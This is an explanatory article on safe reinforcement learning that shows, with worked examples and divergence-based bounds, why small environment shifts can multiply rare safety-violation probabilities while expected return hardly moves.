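# Why small environment shifts multiply rare safety violations while expected return barely moves

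## What do expected return and violation probability measure?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. Researchers use it to train walking robots, drones and systems that recommend insulin doses. These systems must also be safe, since a robot that finishes its task quickly on average may still occasionally hit someone. Safe reinforcement learning adds safety limits to the search for reward. Most of its methods check those limits in one environment, often a simulator, but the program then runs in a slightly different one.

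A small change in the environment may leave average reward almost the same while making an accident that used to happen once in ten thousand runs several times as common. Average reward is a mean over everything that happens in every run, while an accident rate measures how often one rare event happens, so a large change in the rate may have little effect on the mean.

### Policies, episodes and return

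At each step of an RL problem, the environment is in some *state*, such as the position and speed of a car. The program receives an *observation* of that state through its sensors and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a reward. The *policy*, usually a neural network, is the rule that turns observations into actions. The *dynamics* are the rule that determines how a state and an action lead to the next state. They normally involve chance, so the same braking command on the same road does not always stop a car at the same spot. An *episode* is one complete run, from a starting state until the task ends or time runs out.

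The *return* of an episode is the sum of its task rewards. Return varies between episodes, so the training objective is its average, the *expected return*. Many papers also weight later rewards slightly less than earlier ones (discounting), but this doesn't change the difference between an average and a probability.

Safe RL adds a second signal. At every step the environment also produces a *cost*, a number that is zero for acceptable behaviour and positive for unsafe behaviour. The sum over an episode is the *episode cost*, and the *budget*, written $d$, is the limit that the designer puts on it. A problem with both signals and a budget is a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), for which the standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book. With $r_t$ and $c_t$ for the reward and cost at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ for the average over episodes that policy $\pi$ produces, the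 problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d .$$

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, for example, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) compared standard algorithms on simulated tasks. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, and the budget is 25. In the navigation tasks, the cost at each step is the number of safety violations. In the running tasks, the cost is one at each step where the simulated body exceeds a speed limit.

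Constraining the average cost is practical because expected cost, like expected return, is the sum of the expected values at each step. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give this shared structure as a reason for the formulation's popularity, since an algorithm can subtract a weighted cost from the reward and train on the result with ordinary RL methods. The probability that the total cost exceeds 25 can't be broken down this way, because whether one more unsafe step matters depends on how many came before it.

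### Mean cost, broken budgets and catastrophes

The average over episodes can be well below a limit that some individual episodes exceed. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates a cumulative limit with an electric car, whose energy use must stay below its battery charge until it reaches a charging station.

An average can stay within a limit even when some individual totals exceed it. A car whose battery holds 50 units of charge may use 40 per trip on average, but it still runs out on trips that need 60. For this reason, *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* separates constraints on the expected total from constraints on the probability that the total exceeds a threshold.

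Tetteh and Fleming give a clearer numerical example. Suppose a policy incurs zero cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but in one episode in ten the cost is four times the budget.

Three quantities are easy to confuse: the expected episode cost, the probability that an episode's cost exceeds the budget, and the probability that an episode contains a catastrophic event, such as a collision. The table compares four invented policies with the same mean cost. Each unsafe step costs 1, and in the last column, any unsafe step counts as a catastrophic event.

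| Policy | Expected episode cost | Chance of exceeding a budget of 25 | Chance of at least one unsafe step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost 100 in 10% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| Cost 10 in every episode | 10 | 0% | 100% |
| Cost 20 in half of episodes, otherwise 0 | 10 | 0% | 50% |
| Cost 1,000 in 1% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 10 | 1% | 1% |

A CMDP with a budget of 25 accepts all four policies. Whether the second is the safest or the most dangerous depends on what an unsafe step means. Going slightly over a speed limit for ten steps is far less serious than having a collision in every episode.

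Two policies can have the same expected return and the same expected damage but different probabilities of exceeding a damage limit. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) describes a toy problem in which one action earns a unit of reward and does a unit of damage, and the other ends the damage. One policy takes the damaging action five times and then stops. Another takes it with probability 5/6 at every step, which is optimal when expected damage is limited to five. Both average five units of reward and five of damage, but the random policy does more than five units of damage in $(5/6)^6$, or about 33%, of episodes, while the fixed policy never does.

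The same thing happens with trained networks. On a navigation task called PointGoal1, Tetteh and Fleming ran 100 test episodes for each of three policies trained with Constrained Policy Optimization, a standard CMDP algorithm. Mean cost across the three was 19, within the budget of 25, but the ten costliest episodes of each run averaged 139. The policies also did the task poorly, with a return of 2.9 against about 25 for three of the other algorithms. Those three algorithms exceeded the budget even on average, with mean costs of 47 to 52.

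For many physical systems the catastrophe is the natural thing to limit. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, who trained controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone, write the requirement as a probability that the state $s_t$ stays in a safe set $\mathcal{C}$ throughout the episode:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(s_t \in \mathcal{C} \text{ for every } t\big) \ge 1-\delta ,$$

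where $\delta$ is the risk the designer accepts. They stress that this is not equivalent to a limit on expected cumulative cost. The *violation probability*, $p$, is the chance that an episode contains whatever event the constraint forbids, and it can refer to a collision or to an episode cost above budget. A value of $p$ means little until one knows which.

Expected cost equals the probability of the forbidden event when that event can happen at most once per episode and carries a cost of 1. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) uses this identity in a proof. A designer can create the same equality by replacing the ordinary cost with an indicator that is 1 if the episode exceeded the budget and 0 otherwise. But Tangri and Calliess (2026) note in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* that this signal is extremely sparse, so learning from it takes many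 samples, and estimates become unstable as violations become rare.

### How far a mean limits a probability

Mean cost does put some ceiling on the violation probability. The link is Markov's inequality, which holds for any quantity that cannot be negative. For an episode cost $C$ and a threshold $a>0$,

$$\mathbb{P}(C \ge a) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{a}.$$

In the 90/10 example, 100 episodes have a total cost of 1,000. At most 40 of them can have a cost of 25 or more, because 40 × 25 = 1,000. The inequality therefore allows a violation rate of up to 40%, while the true rate is 10%.

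Markov's inequality gives a loose bound where designers most need a tight one. If a policy's mean cost equals the budget, $\mathbb{E}[C]=d$, the inequality shows only that the probability of reaching the budget is at most 1. It also limits the probability of reaching ten times the budget to 1 in 10. With $d=25$, a policy meets that limit exactly if its cost is 250 in a tenth of episodes and zero in the rest. To guarantee through Markov's inequality alone that no more than 1 episode in 10,000 has a cost of 25 or more, the mean cost would have to be 0.0025 or lower.

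When a single unsafe step can be catastrophic, the relevant threshold is one step. Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of visiting any unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. A budget of 0.01 unsafe steps per episode therefore guarantees a violation probability of 1% or less, while a budget of 25 guarantees nothing about that probability because it can't exceed 1 anyway.

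Knowing more about the distribution sometimes gives a tighter bound. Cantelli's inequality, on which Tangri and Calliess base their method, uses the variance $\sigma^2$ as well as the mean $\mu$. It bounds the probability of exceeding the mean by $\lambda$ or more at $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\lambda^2)$. In the 90/10 example, the standard deviation is 30, so Cantelli's bound on the probability of reaching 25 is 80%, which is looser than Markov's 40%. If the mean were still 10 but the standard deviation were 3, Cantelli's bound would be below 4%.

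Designers can also constrain quantities other than the mean. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) studies a *chance constraint*, which requires the probability of exceeding the budget to stay at or below a stated risk level. A *CVaR constraint* (conditional value at risk) limits the average cost of the worst fraction of episodes, such as the costliest tenth. A *worst-case constraint* requires the policy to meet its limit in every environment or distribution in a specified *uncertainty set*.

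### What counts as a shift

All these averages and probabilities are defined for a policy running in a particular environment. The *nominal environment* is where developers trained the policy and checked it against its constraint. A *shift* is a difference between that environment and the one where the policy later runs.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) splits a step of interaction into five parts that can change: the starting state, the observation, how hardware or software carries out the policy, the dynamics and the reward. Two of these matter most when a policy's task and starting conditions stay the same.

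A *dynamics shift* changes $p(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability of reaching the next state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. For example, a car with a worn tyre slides further even when the policy brakes just as hard from the same place and speed. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives degrading parts as a source of changed dynamics in the real world. The policy may also be unable to observe what has changed. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested insulin and meal recommendations on simulated patients whose bodies responded differently from those in training. They found that policies which had met their constraints often violated safety requirements on the new patients.

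An *observation shift* changes $p(o \mid s)$, the distribution of observations the policy receives in each state, while the world behaves as before. If a range sensor reads ten centimetres too long, a wall 40 centimetres away appears to be 50 centimetres away, and the policy brakes too late even though the brakes work normally.

Movement in an environment counts as a shift only when the rule governing it changes. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, obstacles move one cell per step under a fixed rule, which a policy can learn. If the obstacles start moving two cells per step, the environment has shifted. Wibowo and colleagues also warn that good performance under one kind of change does not establish robustness to another, so a car that copes with worn tyres may still fail with a biased sensor.

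### Three ways to report a change

Suppose a shift raises the violation probability from 1 in 10,000 episodes to 1 in 1,000. The *violation ratio*, the probability after the shift divided by the probability before it, is 10. The absolute difference is 0.09 percentage points, or nine extra violations in every 10,000 episodes. The policy meets a fixed limit of 1 in 100 both before and after the shift, but it meets a limit of 1 in 2,000 only before the shift.

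Medical researchers have the same problem when they report the effects of treatments. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, recommends giving both relative and absolute effects when an outcome either happens or does not. Clinicians and lay people tend to overestimate an effect when they see it only as a ratio. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* notes that this danger is greatest for rare outcomes. However, ratios are generally more stable across groups with different starting risks. In RL, a ratio is also undefined when the violation probability before the shift was zero.

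An absolute difference in violation probability is hard to interpret without the number of episodes. Nine extra violations per 10,000 episodes may be tolerable for a laboratory robot that runs a few hundred episodes, but a fleet that completes a million episodes a day would go from 100 violations a day to 1,000.

Industrial risk assessment relies on fixed criteria. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues describe the usual scheme, which classes an estimated risk as unacceptable, broadly acceptable, or, between the two, tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable. A chance constraint is similar but has a single threshold, the risk level $\delta$.

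Whether a method counts as safe after a shift depends on which of these measures is used, and they can rank two methods in opposite orders. Suppose a shift raises one policy's violation probability from 0.01% to 0.1% and another's from 2% to 4%. The second policy does better by the ratio, because its probability doubles while the first's rises tenfold. But after the shift, the second policy's violation probability is 40 times the first's, and if the limit is 1%, the second policy was already over it before the shift.

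## Why can a small shift multiply a rare probability and barely move an average?

A shift makes some episodes more likely and others less likely. *Total variation distance* measures how much probability the shift moves, which equals the largest change in any event's probability. A distance of 0.01 means the shift has in effect replaced 1% of episodes with different ones and left the rest unchanged.

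Suppose every episode has a return between 0 and 1. Replacing 1% of episodes can change the average by at most 0.01, so a policy that averaged 0.80 still averages at least 0.79. The violation probability can also rise by at most 0.01, but if it started at 0.0001, it can reach 0.0101, 101 times its old value.

*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) proves a formula for the highest mean loss that a shift of total variation distance at most $\varepsilon$ can produce. If the loss has maximum $M$, this worst-case mean is $(1-\varepsilon)$ times the average loss over all but the best fraction $\varepsilon$ of outcomes, plus $\varepsilon M$. The worst shift replaces the most favourable outcomes with the worst possible one. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the worst shift for return reduces the best 1% of episodes to zero, and the worst shift for violations turns 1% of episodes, previously safe,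 into collisions.

In absolute terms, then, a violation probability is no more sensitive to a shift than an average is. Its relative change can be much larger because it starts so low. A probability of 0.0001 can grow 10,000-fold, while an average return of 0.80 cannot. Total variation only limits how large a change can be, and the actual change from an ordinary shift depends on which outcomes it makes more or less likely.

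### A car that stops too close to a wall

Suppose a car brakes in front of a wall, and its stopping point varies from run to run, following a normal distribution. Let $X$ be the stopping point relative to the average, in standard deviations, with positive values closer to the wall. The car hits the wall when $X$ exceeds 3.72, which happens in 1 run in 10,000.

Now a worn tyre moves the average stopping point half a standard deviation towards the wall and changes nothing else. The wall is then 3.22 standard deviations from the average, and the collision probability rises to 0.00064, or 6.4 times the original value. If the average moves by a full standard deviation instead, the probability rises to 0.0033, about 33 times the original value.

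The same movement has a smaller effect on common events and a larger one on rarer events:

| Probability before | Distance to the limit (standard deviations) | Violation ratio, average moves by 0.5 | Violation ratio, average moves by 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.28 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.01 | 2.33 | 3.4 | 9.2 |
| 0.0001 | 3.72 | 6.4 | 33 |
| 0.000001 | 4.75 | 10.5 | 87 |

The *likelihood ratio* explains the pattern. It is the number of times more probable an outcome is after the shift than before. When the average of a normal distribution moves by $\mu$ standard deviations, the likelihood ratio at $x$ is

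$$L(x) = e^{\mu x-\mu^2/2}.$$

With $\mu=0.5$, the ratio $L$ is 0.88 at the old average, so a stop there becomes slightly less probable. $L$ is 1.5 at one standard deviation towards the wall, 5.7 at the wall and 10.8 at five standard deviations. The violation ratio is the average of $L$ over the runs that used to end in a collision, and $L$ is large for all of those runs.

Expected return averages over every run, and most runs lie where $L$ is fairly close to 1. Suppose a run without a collision earns 0.8 on average, before and after the shift, and a run with a collision earns 0. If $p$ is the probability of a collision, expected return is $0.8(1-p)$, which falls from 0.7999 to 0.7995 after the half-deviation move and to 0.7974 after the full one. The full move makes collisions 33 times as common but lowers expected return by only 0.3%.

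The same arithmetic applies to any task where a violation can at most reduce its episode's return to zero. If the shift doesn't change the average return of the other episodes, expected return falls by at most the rise in $p$ times that average. A violation probability can therefore go from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 while expected return falls by about 1%. The shift may be easier to see in other averages. In this example, the average stopping point has moved by half a standard deviation or more.

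### The slope of a probability and the slope of an average

The car example depends on the normal distribution, but the underlying reason is general. Let $\theta$ be some property of the environment, such as the grip of a tyre, and let $f_\theta(x)$ be the probability density of an episode $x$ when the policy runs in that environment. The *score* is the derivative of the log density:

$$W(x)=\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log f_\theta(x).$$

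The score is positive for episodes that become more probable as $\theta$ increases and negative for those that become less probable. Its average over all episodes is zero, because the probabilities always sum to 1.

Let $A$ be the set of episodes that contain a violation, so that $p=\int_A f_\theta(x)\,dx$. Differentiating under the integral turns $f_\theta$ into $Wf_\theta$, and dividing the result by $p$ gives

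$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\log p=\frac{1}{p}\int_A W(x)f_\theta(x)\,dx=\mathbb{E}[W\mid A].$$

The relative change in the violation probability is the average score among violating episodes. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2019) uses this average as its index of a rare event's sensitivity to a parameter.

The same step for the return $R(x)$, assuming that the reward function stays the same, gives

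$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}[RW]=\operatorname{Cov}(R,W).$$

The second equality holds because the score has mean zero. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the standard deviations, so expected return changes, per unit of $\theta$, by at most the standard deviation of return times the standard deviation of the score. Neither factor depends on how rare a violation is. The average score among violating episodes is not limited in this way, because those episodes may be the ones with the most extreme scores.

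For the car, when $\theta$ is the average stopping point, the score is $W(x)=x$. Its average is 0 over all runs and 3.96 over the runs that end in a collision. Moving the stopping point by 0.01 standard deviations therefore makes collisions about 4% more common, but changes expected return by at most 0.01 of the standard deviation of return. If that standard deviation is 5% of the mean return, expected return changes by at most 0.05%.

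These slopes describe very small shifts. If the slope of 3.96 stayed the same over a shift of 0.5, collisions would become $e^{1.98}$, or 7.2, times as common. They actually become 6.4 times as common, because the slope falls as collisions become less rare.

### Why the usual bound fails

To calculate the average score among violating episodes, a developer needs violating episodes, and a safe policy produces very few. A bound that uses only ordinary episodes would be more practical. For averages, the standard tool is the Cramér–Rao inequality, which relies on the variance of the score, known as the *Fisher information* $F$. Applied to a violation probability, it gives

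$$\left|\frac{d}{d\theta}\log p\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}\,\sqrt{F}.$$

The right-hand side grows as $1/\sqrt{p}$. In the car example $F=1$, so at $p=0.0001$ the bound is 100, but the true slope is 3.96. Dupuis and colleagues call the bound "rather useless" for rare events because the true sensitivity usually stays moderate however rare the event becomes.

We can learn little about a score's extremes from its variance. A score could be almost exactly zero in every safe episode and 100 in every violating one and still have a variance of 1. The inequality has to hold even in this case, where the shift is aimed precisely at the violations.

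Dupuis and colleagues replace the variance with a quantity that depends on the whole distribution of the score:

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\log p\;\le\;\inf_{\alpha>0}\frac{H(\alpha)+\log(1/p)}{\alpha},\qquad H(\alpha)=\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\alpha W}\big].$$

The exponential gives large scores a very large weight, so a moderate $H(\alpha)$ rules out a score that is extreme in the violating episodes alone. A matching lower bound uses negative $\alpha$. For the car, $H(\alpha)=\alpha^2/2$, and the best choice of $\alpha$ turns the bound into $\sqrt{2\log(1/p)}$:

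| Violation probability | True slope | Bound from $H(\alpha)$ | Cramér–Rao bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 3.03 | 9.95 |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 4.29 | 100 |
| 0.000001 | 4.95 | 5.26 | 1,000 |

One calculation covers every event with probability at least $p$, so the developer does not need a separate simulation for each kind of accident. But for very rare events the best $\alpha$ is large, and $H(\alpha)$ then depends on rare values of the score, which are also hard to sample.

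### Rényi bounds on larger shifts

A slope describes an infinitesimal shift. For a shift of any size, the corresponding tool is the *Rényi divergence*, a family of measures of the difference between two distributions. Let $P$ be the distribution of episodes before the shift and $Q$ the distribution after it. For an order $\alpha>1$,

$$R_\alpha(Q\|P)=\frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[L^\alpha\big].$$

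Higher orders give more weight to episodes whose probability the shift multiplies most. Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, prove that for any event $A$ and any $\alpha>1$,

$$Q(A)\le P(A)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}\;e^{(\alpha-1)R_\alpha(Q\|P)}.$$

They give a lower bound of the same kind. The bound contains the old probability raised to a power, so it shrinks towards zero as the event becomes rarer. A bound based on total variation adds the same 0.01 to $p$, however small $p$ is.

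For the car, the divergence is $\mu^2/2$ at every order. With the best $\alpha$, the upper bound on the violation ratio after a shift of half a standard deviation is 7.5, and the true ratio is 6.4. The lower bound is 0.10, because a shift of the same size in the other direction would make collisions much rarer.

Atar and colleagues work through an example in which a random path evolves over time, which is closer to an episode. The path is a Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. It starts at 0, runs for one unit of time and has a standard deviation of 1 at the end. The probability that it rises above 4 at some point is about 0.0000633. With a constant upward drift of 0.1, their exact formula gives a probability of about 0.0000941, an increase of 49%. The Rényi bound, at its best $\alpha$, allows an increase of 54%. The bound also holds when the drift varies with the path's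 position, as long as the drift never exceeds 0.1 in size, and there is generally no exact formula for the probability when the drift varies this way.

In *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019) explain the contrast between averages and rare events using the log likelihood ratio. Limiting its mean, which is the KL divergence, is enough to limit the change in an ordinary average. A useful limit on the change in a rare probability requires control over all the moments of the log likelihood ratio, which the Rényi divergences provide. In their comparisons, the KL bound was tighter for common events, and each Rényi bound became tighter once the event was rare enough. They recommend computing both and using the smaller bound.

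### What a KL divergence of 0.01 allows

The *KL divergence* from $P$ to $Q$ is the average of $\log L$ over episodes after the shift, measured in *nats* when the logarithm is natural. Moving the car's average stopping point by $\mu$ standard deviations gives a KL divergence of $\mu^2/2$, so the half-deviation move is 0.125 nats.

Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, examine how far a shift of limited size can raise the probability of an event. Their events are the errors of a classifier, but the result holds for any event. Within a KL divergence of $\rho$, a probability $p$ can rise to the largest $q$ that satisfies

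$$(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}+q\log\frac{q}{p}\le\rho .$$

For $\rho=0.01$ and $p=0.0001$, the solution is about 0.0038, which is 38 times the original probability.

The shift that achieves this multiplies the probability of every violating episode by 38 and of every other episode by 0.996. Aigner-Horev and colleagues explain that no other shift does better, because averaging the likelihood ratio separately over violating and safe episodes leaves the violation probability the same and never increases the divergence. Safe episodes keep their relative frequencies, so their average return does not change. If violating episodes have zero return, the overall mean return falls by 0.4%.

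If returns are not heavy-tailed, an approximation in the paper by Dupuis and colleagues implies that a shift with a small KL divergence moves expected return by at most about $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ standard deviations. For 0.01 nats, that is 0.14 standard deviations. A shift that lowers expected return this much has to move probability towards lower-return episodes across the whole range of returns, so it cannot also be the shift that multiplies violations by 38 unless return and violations are almost the same thing.

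A typical physical change can have a much smaller effect than the worst case. If the car's average stopping point moves by 0.14 standard deviations, the KL divergence is also 0.01 nats, but collisions become only 1.7 times as common. The table compares this movement with the worst cases under three measures of the shift's size. The third is the $\chi^2$ divergence, in the version that Aigner-Horev and colleagues use, which is half the variance of the likelihood ratio. Its worst case is $p+\sqrt{2\rho p(1-p)}$.

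| Probability before | Worst ratio, total variation 0.01 | Worst ratio, KL 0.01 | Worst ratio, $\chi^2$ 0.01 | Moving a normal distribution, KL 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 38 | 15 | 1.7 |
| 0.000001 | 10,001 | 1,570 | 142 | 2.0 |

The columns are best compared from top to bottom, because a value of 0.01 means a different amount of change in each measure. Under total variation, the worst ratio grows roughly in proportion to $1/p$. KL is almost as permissive, because the highest reachable probability shrinks only like $\rho/\log(1/p)$ as $p$ goes to zero. The $\chi^2$ ratio grows like $1/\sqrt{p}$, as the Cramér–Rao bound does, since both rely on a variance. For the shifted normal distribution, the ratio hardly grows.

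*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of methods that plan for the worst distribution in a set, describes the worst case as the choice of a fictitious adversary. Such an adversary would single out the episodes in which the car crashes, but a worn tyre has no tendency to do so. A figure such as 38 is therefore an upper limit on the effect of a 0.01-nat shift and a poor forecast of the actual effect. The limit is still useful to a designer who knows the size of a possible shift but not its form, for instance when deciding how much stricter to make a risk level during training.

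KL and $\chi^2$ also cannot measure the size of a shift that gives positive probability to an event that had zero probability before, because both are then infinite. Assuming a finite KL divergence therefore rules out new kinds of accident, such as a collision with an obstacle where the training environment never had one.

### When violations rise only a little

A shift cannot multiply the probability of a violation by more than the largest likelihood ratio of any episode. Dupuis and colleagues include this as the crudest of their bounds, and it holds however rare the violation is. Suppose it rains in 10% of a delivery robot's episodes during training and in 20% afterwards, and the robot behaves as before in each kind of weather. Every rainy episode becomes twice as probable, and every dry one becomes slightly less probable. The probability of a collision can then at most double, whether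 it started at 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000,000.

Many shifts lack this protection. Birrell and colleagues point out that a bounded likelihood ratio requires the new distribution's tails to decay at least as fast as the old one's, which they consider an untenable restriction in many cases. Even the car's small movement violates it, because the likelihood ratio $e^{\mu x-\mu^2/2}$ grows without limit as $x$ increases. A bound at each step also permits much larger ratios over an episode, because the ratios of successive steps multiply.

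The shape of the tail matters too. In a power-law distribution with index 3, the probability of exceeding $x$ falls in proportion to $x^{-3}$. If such a distribution describes how far a robot strays from its path, and a shift makes every deviation 20% larger, the probability of exceeding any distant limit rises by a factor of $1.2^3$, or 1.7. The factor is the same at every level of rarity. The same 20% stretch has a larger effect on tails that fall faster:

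| Probability before | Power law, index 3 | Exponential distribution | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.0001 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| 0.000001 | 1.7 | 10 | 37 |

In a normal distribution, moving a limit slightly closer makes crossing it many times more likely. In a power law, the density falls so slowly that the probability changes little. Shifting the whole distribution has even less effect there. For a standard Pareto distribution with index 3, a common power law, a shift of half a standard deviation makes an event of probability 0.0001 only 6% more common, compared with 540% in the car example.

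Some small changes can still multiply rare probabilities when tails are heavy. If the index drops from 3 to 2.5 in the Pareto example, the probability of 0.0001 becomes 4.6 times as high and the probability of 0.000001 becomes 10 times as high. This change has a KL divergence of only 0.018 nats. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) derives the worst-case tail within a KL limit around a heavy-tailed model. That tail falls only like $1/\log x$, slower than any power law. Light-tailed models have a similar weakness. *What's in a ball?* (2015) finds that even around the models for which KL works best, distributions with fairly heavy tails can lie within a fixed KL distance.

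A designer also has to know whether the system's tail is heavy or light. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024) reports that, at the same level of rarity, a reliable estimate of the probability requires more data when the tail is heavy. Heavy-tailed systems, whose violation rates change least under a simple stretch of the distribution, therefore also have the rates that are hardest to estimate.

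Some shifts change return without changing the rate of violations. Suppose a warehouse robot collides only at one blind corner, and the floor becomes slippery in a distant, unobstructed aisle. The robot takes longer to finish and earns less, but collisions stay as rare as before. The score then averages zero among violating episodes but has a nonzero covariance with return. A shift can also make the system safer. If the car's average stopping point moves half a standard deviation away from the wall, collisions fall to about an eighth of their old rate.

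### When expected return falls as well

Expected return moves noticeably when return varies a lot and is closely tied to whatever the shift changes. Suppose the car's return is perfectly correlated with how far from the wall it stops. Moving the stopping point half a standard deviation closer to the wall then lowers expected return by half of the return's standard deviation. That is a 2.5% loss if the return's standard deviation is 5% of its mean, and a 50% loss if it is as large as the mean, which can happen when many episodes fail. Collisions become 6.4 times as common in both cases.

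Large penalties in the reward have the same effect. Suppose a safe run earns 1 and a collision earns −1,000. At a collision probability of 0.0001, expected return is 0.90. A shift of half a standard deviation raises that probability to 0.00064 and reduces expected return by 60%, to 0.36. The average is sensitive to the shift here because rare episodes account for much of it.

Birrell and colleagues give an example of such an average outside RL. They fitted a distribution to the lifetimes of 124 lithium-ion batteries and examined the expected failure rate, the mean of 1/lifetime. This mean depends heavily on batteries that fail very early, which are rare in the data. Limiting the KL divergence gives no finite bound on the failure rate, but their Rényi method does. More generally, *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025) shows that even if a model's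 mean is finite, distributions within a fixed KL divergence of the model may have infinite means. This can happen to a return that sums unbounded penalties, but not to one bounded between 0 and 1.

Finally, a large enough shift makes violations common enough to noticeably lower expected return. In the version of the car example where a safe run earns 0.8 and a collision earns nothing, a shift of two standard deviations makes collisions 428 times as common and lowers expected return by 4%. A shift of three standard deviations brings collisions to 24% of runs and lowers expected return by almost a quarter.

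## Why are trained policies so exposed to small changes?

The braking example assumes a distance of 3.72 standard deviations between the car's average stopping point and the wall. For a trained policy, training determines this distance and usually leaves a small margin, because operating near a limit tends to earn more reward. Long episodes also give the policy thousands of chances to fail, and a mistake at one step changes the states it encounters later.

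### How reward uses up the margin

Suppose a robot's return is proportional to its speed, and any speed above 1 is a violation. The policy sets a target speed, and the actual speed in each episode is normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 0.02. The safety constraint caps the probability of a violation at 0.001, so the target can be at most 0.938. The best policy uses that maximum because return increases with speed.

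Now the robot gets a motor that is 2% stronger, and the same commands produce an average speed of 0.957. Expected return rises by 2%, so a developer who monitored only return would see an improvement. But the limit is 2.15 standard deviations above the average instead of 3.09, so the violation probability rises to 0.016, about 16 times its old value.

Better control doesn't protect the robot if training converts the extra precision into speed:

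| Standard deviation of speed | Fastest target allowed | Violation probability with the stronger motor | Violation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.876 | 0.004 | 4 |
| 0.02 | 0.938 | 0.016 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 0.969 | 0.12 | 125 |
| 0.005 | 0.985 | 0.80 | 802 |

All four robots have a violation probability of 0.001 before the change, and the change raises each robot's return by 2%. The most precise robot is the fastest and also the most exposed, because 2% of its speed is almost four standard deviations.

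A designer can keep a policy further from the real limit by training it against a stricter one. *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020) calls the reduction in the limit a *backoff*. Large backoffs satisfy the constraint but lower performance, and small ones may not keep violations as rare as required. In the example with a standard deviation of 0.02, lowering the target from 0.938 to 0.90 reduces return by 4%. The violation probability with the stronger motor is then about 0.00002 instead of 0.016. But the violation ratio rises to 72, because violations were so much rarer with the original motor. A backoff therefore helps to meet a fixed limit but may not reduce the ratio.

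### Tempting policies

*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of the speed example. A policy is *feasible* if its expected cost is within the budget, and the *optimal* policy is the feasible one with the highest expected return. A *tempting policy* has a higher expected return than the optimal policy. Every tempting policy breaks the constraint, because no feasible policy has a higher expected return than the optimal one.

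A problem is tempting if it has at least one tempting policy. In a problem without any, a developer could ignore cost and maximise return, since the best feasible policy would already earn as much as any other. In a tempting problem, the optimal policy $\pi^*$ uses the whole budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]=d .$$

To see why, suppose the robot has only two policies, with targets of 0.90 and 0.96. The slow policy almost never breaks the speed limit, while the fast one breaks it in 2.3% of episodes. With a budget of 0.001, only the slow policy is feasible, and it leaves nearly all of the budget unused. If the robot instead picked a policy at random before each episode, choosing the fast one 4.4% of the time, its expected cost would be 0.001, the full budget, and its expected return would rise from 0.900 to 0.903. The slow policy is therefore not optimal when the robot can mix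 the two.

The proof does the same for any policy whose expected cost $c^*$ is below the budget. If a tempting policy has expected cost $c'$, the mixture uses it with probability

$$\frac{d-c^*}{c'-c^*}.$$

The mixture costs exactly $d$ and earns more than the original policy, which therefore cannot be optimal.

This argument relies on an augmented class of policies, whose actions can depend on a random draw made at the start of the episode. Liu and colleagues think the augmentation is unnecessary in most environments, because ordinary policies can reach the budget exactly. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the equality by instead mixing how often two policies visit each state and action. It then uses the result to design an algorithm that steers training towards the budget, although the algorithm's guarantees for the policy's parameters are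 only local.

The equality also holds only in expectation, as Liu and colleagues point out.

### What an exhausted budget implies

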